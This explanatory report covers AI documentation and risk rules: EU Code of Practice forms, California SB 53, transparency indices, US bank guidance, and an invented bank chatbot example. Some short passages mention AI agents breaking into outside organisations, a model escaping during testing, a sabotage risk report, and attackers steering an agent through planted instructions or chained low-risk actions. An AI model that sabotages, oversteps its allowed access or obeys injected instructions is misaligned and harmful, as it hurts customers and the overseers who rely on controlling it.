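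The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, of which downstream providers receive about 1,100. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that an earlier draft did not let these providers see the architecture, data management practices or energy use. The final form tells them the architecture and how the developer cleaned the data, but not the energy use.

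A bigger problem for the hospital is that the form has no field for known risks or test results, so a completed form could omit how often the model makes things up. A separate rule in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) partly compensates for this by letting a downstream provider request further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer should normally answer within 14 days, but may still protect its trade secrets.

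The company that built the summariser could therefore ask the developer how often the model adds facts that aren't in the source document. A hospital that only buys the finished product isn't a downstream provider, so the form has no column for it and the hospital depends on its supplier to ask.

Developers must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The chapter encourages but doesn't require them to publish it. It exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

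### The Safety and Security Model Report

The risks and test results are in a different document, which the European Commission requires only from signatories whose models pose systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Safety and Security Model Report has these main fields:

- **Description:** the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, how people use it, and how its versions differ.
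- **Specification:** the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives before a user types anything).
- **Reasons for proceeding:** why the risks are acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, how the company made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it.
- **Risk assessment:** the risks, estimates of their size, assumptions about use, and all relevant test results, with the method and marking of each test.
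- **Safety measures:** every measure in place, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations.
- **Security measures:** which attackers the company means to keep out, such as criminals or its own staff, and how.
- **Plans:** how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and any new safeguards.
- **Outside reports:** findings by external evaluators and security reviewers, or the grounds for not using an evaluator.
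- **Wider changes:** discoveries that affect risk beyond this model, such as a much cheaper way to train one.

The risk assessment must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. In an invented example, a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks when its abilities are fully drawn out and 3% with its safeguards on. The difference is an estimate of how much the safeguards help, at least against people as skilled and patient as the testers, whereas a yes/no table would record only that safeguards exist.

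Some omissions are easy to catch by comparing one field with another. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking the specification against the company's advertisements, its safety framework and the tests in the report. If a company tests whether its model refuses to help hackers but doesn't list hacking among the topics to refuse, the specification is probably incomplete.

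The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends the reasons for proceeding and the section on wider changes without delay. A developer must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months. It must also update a report when something seriously undermines its case for accepting the risk, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

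The public sees much less. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved one. A hospital may therefore never see the most informative document about the model.

### Who has signed, and what changed in August 2026

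The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Companies that have not signed don't have to use the Code's forms, but the Act still requires them to document their models.

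The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the rules took effect. A buyer therefore can't assume that an older model has the required documentation.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The law firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrections. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for downstream providers to report a developer. The company behind the summariser could use this channel if a developer refused to hand over its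 part of the documentation.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Companies that don't answer can eventually be fined, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

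Several of these questions correspond to fields in the Model Report. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The companies' agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such cases. A Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model that escapes during testing may not have one yet.

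### System cards and California's reports

Developers published long reports on their models before any law required them. A system card, which a developer releases with a model, usually gives test results and describes the safeguards. A risk report presents an argument about how much danger remains, often for several models at once. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* of October 2025, for example, argued that the risk of its deployed models deliberately causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. A risk report resembles the "reasons for proceeding" field of the EU's Model Report, while a system card mostly covers the description and the tests.

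California made part of this mandatory with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the basic fields: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and general restrictions on use.

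A small frontier developer could fill in all of these without mentioning any risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this in a system card instead of a separate report. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

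Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, predates both SB 53 and the final Code, so it shows what one developer disclosed without either. This table compares it with some of the fields in the two EU forms:

| Field | In the card | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the data | Filled | Public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and synthetic data |
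| Amount of data | Empty | No figure |
| Number of parameters | Empty | No figure |
| Computing and energy for training | Empty | No figures for the model |
| Test results | Filled | Results on harmful requests, hacking, weapons, deception and other subjects |
| Reasons for proceeding | Filled | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, so it added safeguards |
| Outside evaluation | Filled | Apollo Research, a testing organisation, advised against releasing an early version |
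| Random samples of outputs | Partly filled | Examples that Anthropic selected |
| Plans for the next six months | Empty | No account of the next versions |

The card is much more informative about risk than the EU's Model Documentation Form. For example, it reports that people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% without it. A reader can ask how many people took part and who marked the plans. But the card omits nearly all the basic numbers about size and training that the form would give the AI Office.

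Some of its empty fields matter more than others. The hospital could manage without the number of parameters, but the lack of random samples is more serious, because a developer that picks its own examples can make a model look safer or more interesting than it usually is. The row on outside evaluation needs more than "external evaluation: yes", which would leave out Apollo's warning and the fact that it was about a version Anthropic did not release.

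### How complete are the disclosures?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers a particular subject, and a company earns a point if it discloses enough about it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about the data and computing they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

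The averages before and after the fall aren't directly comparable, because the index also changed. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Without those two, the average would be about 45, so including them explains only part of the fall.

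Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company can fill gaps in a report that an outsider can't, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to take part.

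The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, applies a similar method to products that can act for their users. It covers 30 agents with 45 fields each. The researchers used public information and correspondence with the developers, and found nothing for 198 of the 1,350 fields, about 15%. Information about safety testing was missing far more often. For 25 of the 30 agents, there were no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by third parties.

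Partnership on AI, a non-profit, examined how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports and looked at four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately rather than publicly. The EU's forms are an example, since the AI Office can see far more than the public can.

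All these studies measure whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. A company that published poor test results in full would score higher than one that kept good results secret, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest of the 13.

### Is a common format worth having?

A blank field in a template is much easier to notice than a missing test in a free-form report, where a developer can write 50 pages about the tests that went well. Standard questions can also lead developers to disclose new information. When developers prepared reports for the 2024 transparency index, they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

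A common template saves work. A hospital can compare two suppliers' forms directly, and a regulator with a few dozen staff can ask every developer for the same information. Without a common template, each buyer would have to write its own questionnaire, and each developer would have to answer hundreds of slightly different ones.

The main objection to these templates is that people may treat a completed form as evidence of safety. A hospital's purchasing department, under time pressure, can check that every box is filled in far more easily than it can judge the answers. The supplier then has a reason to write something plausible in each box, and the hospital will have a reassuring document on file that nobody has tested. Even the transparency chapter of the EU's Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

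This objection is stronger for some fields than for others. A false release date is easy to expose and wouldn't hurt a patient. The statement "we filter harmful outputs" counts as a documented control, but it is evidence only that the company says it has a filter. SB 53 gives such statements somewhat more weight by prohibiting materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. However, it exempts claims that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer can honestly describe a safeguard that doesn't work.

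More specific fields would reduce the problem. The hospital's form could ask for the number of serious falsehoods found, the number of summaries checked, who checked them, when, and on which version, instead of asking whether the supplier mitigates confabulation. The hospital could compare an answer such as "Eight in 10,000, checked by two doctors in October, version 3.1" with its limit and try to reproduce the result on its own records. A supplier that has never run such a test could answer "yes" to the original question, but would have to leave the new fields blank or lie.

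## How companies adapt a profile to their own use

A buyer has to know which risks matter for its own product before it can write specific questions for a supplier. A published profile covers hundreds of possible uses, but most companies have only a few. US banks are a good example because their industry has rewritten NIST's framework for finance and government examiners can ask banks how they control their systems.

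### The financial-sector framework

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released a glossary of AI terms and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Neither creates new legal obligations, as ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) explains. A partnership of government bodies and financial firms developed both, and Treasury planned four more resources, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The framework is meant for banks, credit unions, insurers and their suppliers.

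It keeps the functions, categories and subcategories of the AI RMF and adds 230 control objectives underneath. A control objective states what a control must achieve and leaves the means to the organisation. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) gives a detailed account, though KPMG helped to write the framework and sells services for applying it. The framework has four parts:

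- **Questionnaire:** places a firm in one of four stages of AI adoption.
- **Risk and control matrix:** links each objective to a risk, to the stages at which it applies and to a subcategory of the AI RMF.
- **Guidebook:** explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix.
- **Reference guide:** gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective.

In total, there are 1,150 example controls and 920 examples of evidence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* says the reference guide is more than 400 pages long and recommends it particularly to auditors.

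The framework adds detail to NIST's objectives. For example, under NIST's Govern 1.1, an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements for AI. Under the financial version, GV-1.1.1, the organisation builds laws, contracts and sector rules into its policies and daily operations, updates its documents, and verifies that it still complies as the rules change. A bank's evidence might be a dated list of the rules that apply to each system, with the name of the person who last checked it. The financial version is easier to audit than NIST's, but it doesn't specify how often the bank should check.

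The financial framework also seems to put more weight on policies and responsibilities than the Generative AI Profile does, and less on testing, although one objective can contain several tasks. Govern has 81 of the framework's 230 objectives (35%) and Measure has 59 (26%), whereas in the Profile Govern has 27% of the actions and Measure has 34%. The framework isn't itself a risk assessment, as KPMG notes, so a bank could work through all 230 objectives and still not know how often its chatbot gives customers misleading answers.

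### How the questionnaire shortens the list

The questionnaire covers six subjects: business impact, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. For each, the firm picks the statement closest to its current practice. The answers put it in one of these stages:

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Objectives that apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
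| Initial | None in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | Isolated tools for non-critical tasks, with no sensitive data and no contact with customers | More than at Initial |
| Evolving | AI affects some outcomes but not critical decisions, and the firm builds no models itself | More than at Minimal |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data or in-house models, in critical functions | 230 |

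A small credit union at the Initial stage can postpone 209 objectives, or 91% of the list. This is sensible because a firm with almost no AI would waste time on controls for autonomous agents.

The drawback is that a firm that underestimates its stage is given fewer objectives and can miss essential controls. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* warns of this, and adds that the answers are subjective and that people in the same organisation may disagree. It recommends leaning towards the more mature stage. This mostly means extra reading, because the firm can strike out an irrelevant objective and record why.

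Giving the whole firm a single stage can also hide its riskiest use. Suppose a bank has 30 harmless internal tools and one chatbot that discusses customers' accounts. If staff answer with the typical tool in mind, the bank will be rated Minimal, even though that stage excludes sensitive data and contact with customers. Staff should answer for the riskiest tool instead.

### Why the model-risk guidance left out generative AI

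On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for banks on the risks of statistical models, with SR 26-2, also called OCC Bulletin 2026-13. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The agencies gave no further reason, but their definition of a model suggests one. It covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank can check a credit model's prediction that 3% of a group of borrowers will default by waiting and counting the defaults. A chatbot's answer to a complaint can't be checked against a later figure in this way, so somebody has to judge whether it was right. The supplier may also change the model before the bank finishes checking it.

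The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old guidance fitted language models badly and was slowing thoughtful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it, while examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI. The new guidance wasn't binding in any case. The OCC states that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks kept their legal duties but lost a shared idea of what an adequate check of a language model looks like. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

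### The guides for examiners

State regulators were the first to offer examiners something more specific. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the OCC supervises many of the largest, which have national charters. Also that September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some tools for the job.

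The OCC's own guide followed on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. It concerns mainly generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance had left out. The OCC groups its sixteen components into six pillars, and two of the components belong to two pillars each:

| Pillar | Question for the examiner | Components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
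| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong? | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions? | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it, and who is accountable? | Governance; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
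| Assurance | What is the evidence that the controls still work? | Testing; documentation; supplier risk; internal audit |

Human oversight comes in two forms. A "human in the loop" approves outputs before anyone uses them, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that the person on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. An employee who is authorized to intervene but has 200 live chats on one screen lacks that ability.

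The OCC suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster adds other factors, such as whether an action is reversible and how sensitive the data is.

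Sorting uses into tiers has two weaknesses. First, several low-tier actions can combine into a high-tier outcome, which *Agentic Accountability* calls "tier laundering". For example, changing a customer's phone number and sending a login code may each look minor, but an attacker who persuades an agent to do both can take over the account. Second, people apply tiers differently. In the paper's test of its own tiers on 177 AI incidents, agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A bank could have two people classify each use separately and then settle their differences.

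The OCC's guide sets no requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with the guide. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have nonetheless suggested banks use it to check whether their existing controls are adequate. This use is reasonable as long as the bank doesn't tell customers that it "meets the OCC's AI standard", because no such standard exists.

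### An invented example: a bank's customer-service assistant

The bank in this example and all its figures are invented. It has $40 billion in assets and wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions in about 60,000 conversations a month. It buys access to a language model and builds the rest of the chatbot itself. The bank places itself at the Evolving stage because the chatbot talks to customers about their accounts but makes no critical decisions and uses no in-house model.

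The work starts with an entry in the bank's inventory:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Customer-service assistant, version 1.0 |
| Model | The supplier's model, with its exact version number |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| May do | Explain fees and rules, report balances, freeze a lost card |
| May not do | Move money, change contact details, advise on loans |
| Data | The bank's published terms and the records of the customer who is logged in |
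| Off switch | The duty manager, who can send all chats to staff |

Next, the owner goes through the twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile and keeps six. The assistant might state a false rule (confabulation), reveal another customer's balance (data privacy), follow instructions planted by an attacker (information security) or give worse answers in Spanish (harmful bias). Customers might mistake it for a person (human-AI configuration), and the supplier might change the model without warning (value chain). The owner records a reason for leaving out each of the other six. Weapons information, for example, is left out because the assistant refuses questions unrelated to banking, a claim the bank then has to test.

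An assistant that misstates a rule can cost a customer money. Under federal rules, a customer who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing the loss usually can't lose more than $50, but one who waits longer can lose up to $500. An assistant that tells a customer to report the loss "within the month" could therefore cost that person an extra $450.

The bank sorts its AI systems into three tiers. In the lowest tier, staff check every output. The middle tier is for systems that talk to customers or take easily reversible actions on their own, and the top tier is for those that move money or decide on credit. The assistant belongs in the middle tier because its wrong answers can cost customers money, but the bank can usually refund the loss, and staff can unfreeze a card.

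The bank chooses four main controls. The assistant answers questions about rules only from approved text. The bank's own software, rather than the model, selects which records to fetch, so the model never receives another customer's data. Staff take over any conversation about fraud. The contract requires the supplier to give 60 days' notice before changing the model.

Before testing, the bank decides that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below two serious errors per 1,000 conversations. In a pilot, staff check each answer before the customer receives it, and two employees review a random sample of 3,000 conversations for serious errors. They find six, or 2 per 1,000, with an interval of about 0.7 to 4.4, so the assistant fails. Four of the errors concern deadlines, so the developers replace the model's wording on deadlines with fixed answers written by the bank's lawyers.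 A new sample of 3,000 contains one serious error, with an interval of about 0.01 to 1.9 per 1,000, and the assistant narrowly passes.

The record should include the failed test, because a team that keeps repeating the test without fixing anything may eventually pass by luck. If the true rate were 2 per 1,000, a single test would pass less than 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one pass in ten tests would be 16%.

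To test privacy, testers log in as one customer and try 300 times to obtain another customer's data, without success. Red-teaming doesn't establish a failure rate, so the bank relies more on the design of its software, which another team reviews.

The bank can now estimate the residual risk. One error in 3,000 conversations means about 20 errors a month. If one in ten of those errors costs a customer money, and the average loss is $300, the expected loss is $600 a month. At the upper end of the interval, it is about $3,300. The bank accepts this risk and decides to refund the customers. It lists the risk of leaked conversations separately because the estimate doesn't cover it.

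The evidence file contains the two marked samples, the testers' instructions, the software review, the contract clause and the reasons for the tier. The bank's model-risk team, which didn't build the assistant, marks some of the conversations again. The chief risk officer then signs the approval, which names the version tested and lapses if the supplier changes the model or the bank gives the assistant new powers. The power to issue refunds, for instance, would move the assistant to the top tier.

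After launch, staff review 1,000 conversations a month, and the owner must suspend the assistant if they find three or more serious errors. If the rate of serious errors rose to 2 per 1,000, this rule would trigger a suspension in only about one month in three, so the bank also tracks complaints.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many companies would have skipped the dollar estimates and used a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose the same bank scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A likelihood of less than 10% a year scores 1, 10% to 50% scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. Losses below $100,000 score 1, those up to $1 million score 2, and larger ones score 3. Here are three risks, again with invented figures:

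| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix score | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement over false information about fees | 11% | $110,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $12,100 |
| Fraudsters exploit the assistant | 49% | $990,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $485,100 |
| Leak of customers' conversations | 5% | $20 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | $1,000,000 |

The settlement and the fraud get the same score, although the expected loss from the fraud is 40 times that from the settlement. The leak has the highest expected loss, more than 80 times that from the settlement, but it gets the lowest score, so a bank that dealt with its risks in order of score would leave it until last.

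In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that such grids can give identical ratings to very different risks and higher ratings to smaller ones. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more severe risks tend to be rarer, he found, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance. AI risks often follow this pattern. Chatbots make small mistakes every day, while a mass data leak is rare and very expensive.

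Nobody knows the chance of a leak to within a percentage point, which is the usual defence of the matrix, but a matrix hides that uncertainty instead of reducing it. The bank could write down a 1% to 10% chance of a leak each year and a loss of $5 million to $40 million, which gives an expected loss of $50,000 to $4 million a year. Even the bottom of that range is four times the expected loss from the settlement. A matrix can still work as a summary for a board meeting if the estimates are beside it. Expected loss is also an incomplete guide, because it can equate one ruinous loss with many small ones.

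### What the bank cannot check about its supplier

The bank's tests cover the assistant's behaviour but not how the supplier made the model. The bank can't inspect the training data, so it doesn't know whether the model memorised personal information or whether the supplier's benchmark questions leaked into the data. It can't tell whether the supplier has stopped a harmful behaviour or only made it harder to trigger. It also can't see failures at the supplier's other customers unless somebody reports them. The bank might miss a small change to the model, so the contract requires the supplier to give notice of changes.

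Contracts only partly solve this. A supplier's promise to give notice of changes helps little if the supplier depends on another company's model and learns of changes late. According to American Banker, supplier contracts also cap liability at 12 months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the invented bank pays its supplier $400,000 a year and a leak costs $20 million, the bank could have to cover $19.6 million itself, even if the supplier caused the leak.

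The bank can still limit what a faulty model does. The Cyber Risk Institute, which publishes the financial-sector framework, listed "compensating controls" in a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. These include checks on inputs and outputs, benchmarking, staged deployment and strict limits on a system's boundaries. None of them requires the bank to see inside the model. They work best against failures the bank can recognise from outside, such as an account number in an answer. An output filter is much less likely to catch a plausible but false statement about the bank's rules.

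A bank can also change suppliers, but this takes time. If it depends on a single model, it may have to accept a change it dislikes, but if it has tested a second model in advance, it can threaten to leave. The test questions and marking rules are worth owning because they let the bank compare a new model with the old one within days.

### Tables that map one framework to another

A bank that operates in several countries may have to deal with the AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Consultants and standards bodies publish tables, often called crosswalks, that match parts of one framework to parts of another. These tables save work because a single test report can often serve as evidence under all three frameworks.

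Dhiman argues that these tables can mislead because the documents differ in ways that matching cannot remove. The AI Act is binding law, while the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, though a company can be certified against the ISO standard. They also differ in scope. The Act regulates systems and the companies that supply or use them, the AI RMF covers risk management over a system's life, and the ISO standard covers an organisation's management processes.

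The EU AI Act, the AI RMF and the ISO standard all call for some kind of risk assessment, but a table that ticks all three would hide how they differ. If a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, the Act treats the model as high-risk because assessing people's creditworthiness is on its list of high-risk uses, while under the AI RMF the bank estimates the risk in its own setting. An ISO certificate would show that the bank has a process for assessing risk, but that process might work well for most systems and badly for this one. Neither the certificate nor the bank's own estimate would prove that the model meets the Act's requirements.

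Mapping tables also go out of date. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. According to KPMG, the references for the financial-sector framework include SR 11-7, model-risk guidance that regulators withdrew and replaced two months after Treasury released the framework. The same list mislabels NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, as "AI RMF 1.0". Such errors can spread when companies copy a table without opening the documents it cites.

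### Do companies use these documents?

Google and Microsoft both organised their 2025 reports on responsible AI around the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Google also reported that an outside assessment against the framework had rated its cloud AI programme "mature". These accounts show that the framework influences how big companies describe their work. They are weaker evidence that it changed what the companies do, since both had AI policies before NIST published it.

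Surveys mostly cover AI governance in general. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and Credo AI found in 2025 that 77% of the organisations they surveyed were working on AI governance, which could range from a first meeting to a full programme. American Banker cites a 2026 report by Deloitte Global in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. Companies usually rate themselves in such surveys, so the true share with a mature model could be lower.

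There appears to be no public count of the firms that use the financial-sector framework. KPMG reports that more than 100 financial organisations helped develop it, which suggests interest, but an organisation can comment on a draft without ever applying the final version. A useful survey would cover which objectives a bank has applied to which systems, and what it changed as a result.

The American Banker article claims that most institutions have an AI committee, a ban on unapproved tools and a list of approved ones, but it gives no survey data. It usefully distinguishes a policy against unapproved tools, which is an instruction, from governance, which requires auditable evidence that employees follow the policy and a defined consequence when they don't. The article also suggests asking a bank to name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes, which any bank could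 try in an afternoon.

### Legal reasons to follow a profile

Texas offers the most direct legal incentive. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also provides a defence that refers to the Generative AI Profile.

The statute protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile or another recognised AI risk framework. Lawyers often describe this as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST, but compliance alone isn't enough if somebody else uncovers the violation and the company's review did not. A company can also qualify for the defence in ways that don't depend on the profile, including by discovering the violation through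 red-teaming.

It is unclear what substantial compliance with the profile would mean. NIST lets organisations choose among its 212 actions, so a company could argue that 40 well-chosen ones are enough. The Texas attorney general, who enforces the law, could reply that the company left out the ones that mattered. A dated record of the reasons for each choice would probably help the company more than a high number of actions. Because the law refers to the "most recent version", a revision by NIST would change the standard without a vote in Texas.

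The incentive is also weaker because the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, so many companies will never need the defence. Banks have even less reason to rely on it, because the law treats a federally insured institution as complying with its ban on discrimination if it follows federal and state banking law.

Legal incentives to adopt a framework can change quickly. Colorado's original AI Act gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, but the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. A company that had adopted the AI RMF for that defence then had to check what the new law offered, though any improvements it had made to its systems remained useful.

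For banks, pressure from examiners and business partners probably matters more than either state law. ZwillGen expects the financial-sector framework to become a reference in examinations, internal audits, supplier oversight and contract negotiations, even if no regulator formally adopts it. For example, a large bank could require its suppliers to document certain objectives, and a small software company that supplies the bank would in practice have to do so.

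Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the two federal regulators set standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. This could discourage banks from producing paperwork for its own sake, but it could also make it harder for an examiner to object to a missing inventory or an untested off switch before either has cost the bank money. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called for regulators to drop the limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

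## How a written control becomes a verified mitigation

A supplier's statement that its model "has an output filter" only documents a control. The control becomes a verified mitigation when evidence, preferably from an independent source, shows that it reduces the risk it targets. People often treat a documented control as a verified mitigation, although there are five separate claims to check first.

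### Five claims about one filter

The invented bank's customer-service assistant may not advise on loans, so the bank adds its own output filter to block answers that do.

| Claim | Evidence needed | The bank's filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document describes the control | A dated specification with a named owner | Two pages define loan advice and require the filter to check every answer |
| The control is in place | Settings, code or a live demonstration | An auditor sees the filter block an answer |
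| It operated over a period | Records from the whole period | Logs contain a filter decision for every answer from January to June |
| It reduces the targeted failure | Failure rates with and without it | Loan advice reaches customers in 1.8 conversations per 1,000 instead of 12 |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of what remains, a limit set in advance, and approval by someone with authority | The bank's limit is 50 such conversations a month |

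The figures in the fourth row come from a pilot of 10,000 conversations, in which staff check every answer before the customer receives it. The filter records its decisions without blocking anything. The assistant offers loan advice in 120 conversations, and the filter flags 102 of them and misses 18. With blocking turned on, it would therefore stop the loan advice in 85% of these cases.

The assistant has 60,000 conversations a month, so about 108 with loan advice would still get through, more than twice the bank's limit. The first four claims are true and the fifth is false, so the bank has to improve the filter, narrow what the assistant discusses, or persuade whoever set the limit to raise it.

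The fifth claim can also be true when the fourth is false. Another bank's assistant might offer loan advice only once in 10,000 conversations. With the same traffic, that bank would see about six cases a month even if its filter did nothing. So a low number of incidents, though good for customers, isn't evidence that a particular control reduced them.

An undocumented filter can work well, but an engineer who doesn't know what it is for might remove it during an upgrade.

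### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess the design of a control separately from its operation. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people and software carry it out as described. It has operating effectiveness if it worked that way in practice throughout a period.

Suppose the bank's filter reads chat messages but not the PDF letters that the assistant can also send. That is a design fault, and running the filter flawlessly won't fix it. Or suppose the filter takes too long on busy evenings, so the software sends the answer without waiting for it. The control then isn't operating, though its design may be sound.

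A supplier may offer as evidence a SOC 2 report, a common kind of audit report on a technology supplier's controls. Accountants write two types. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and Type 2 also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type 1 report gives a bank no evidence about the controls after that date.

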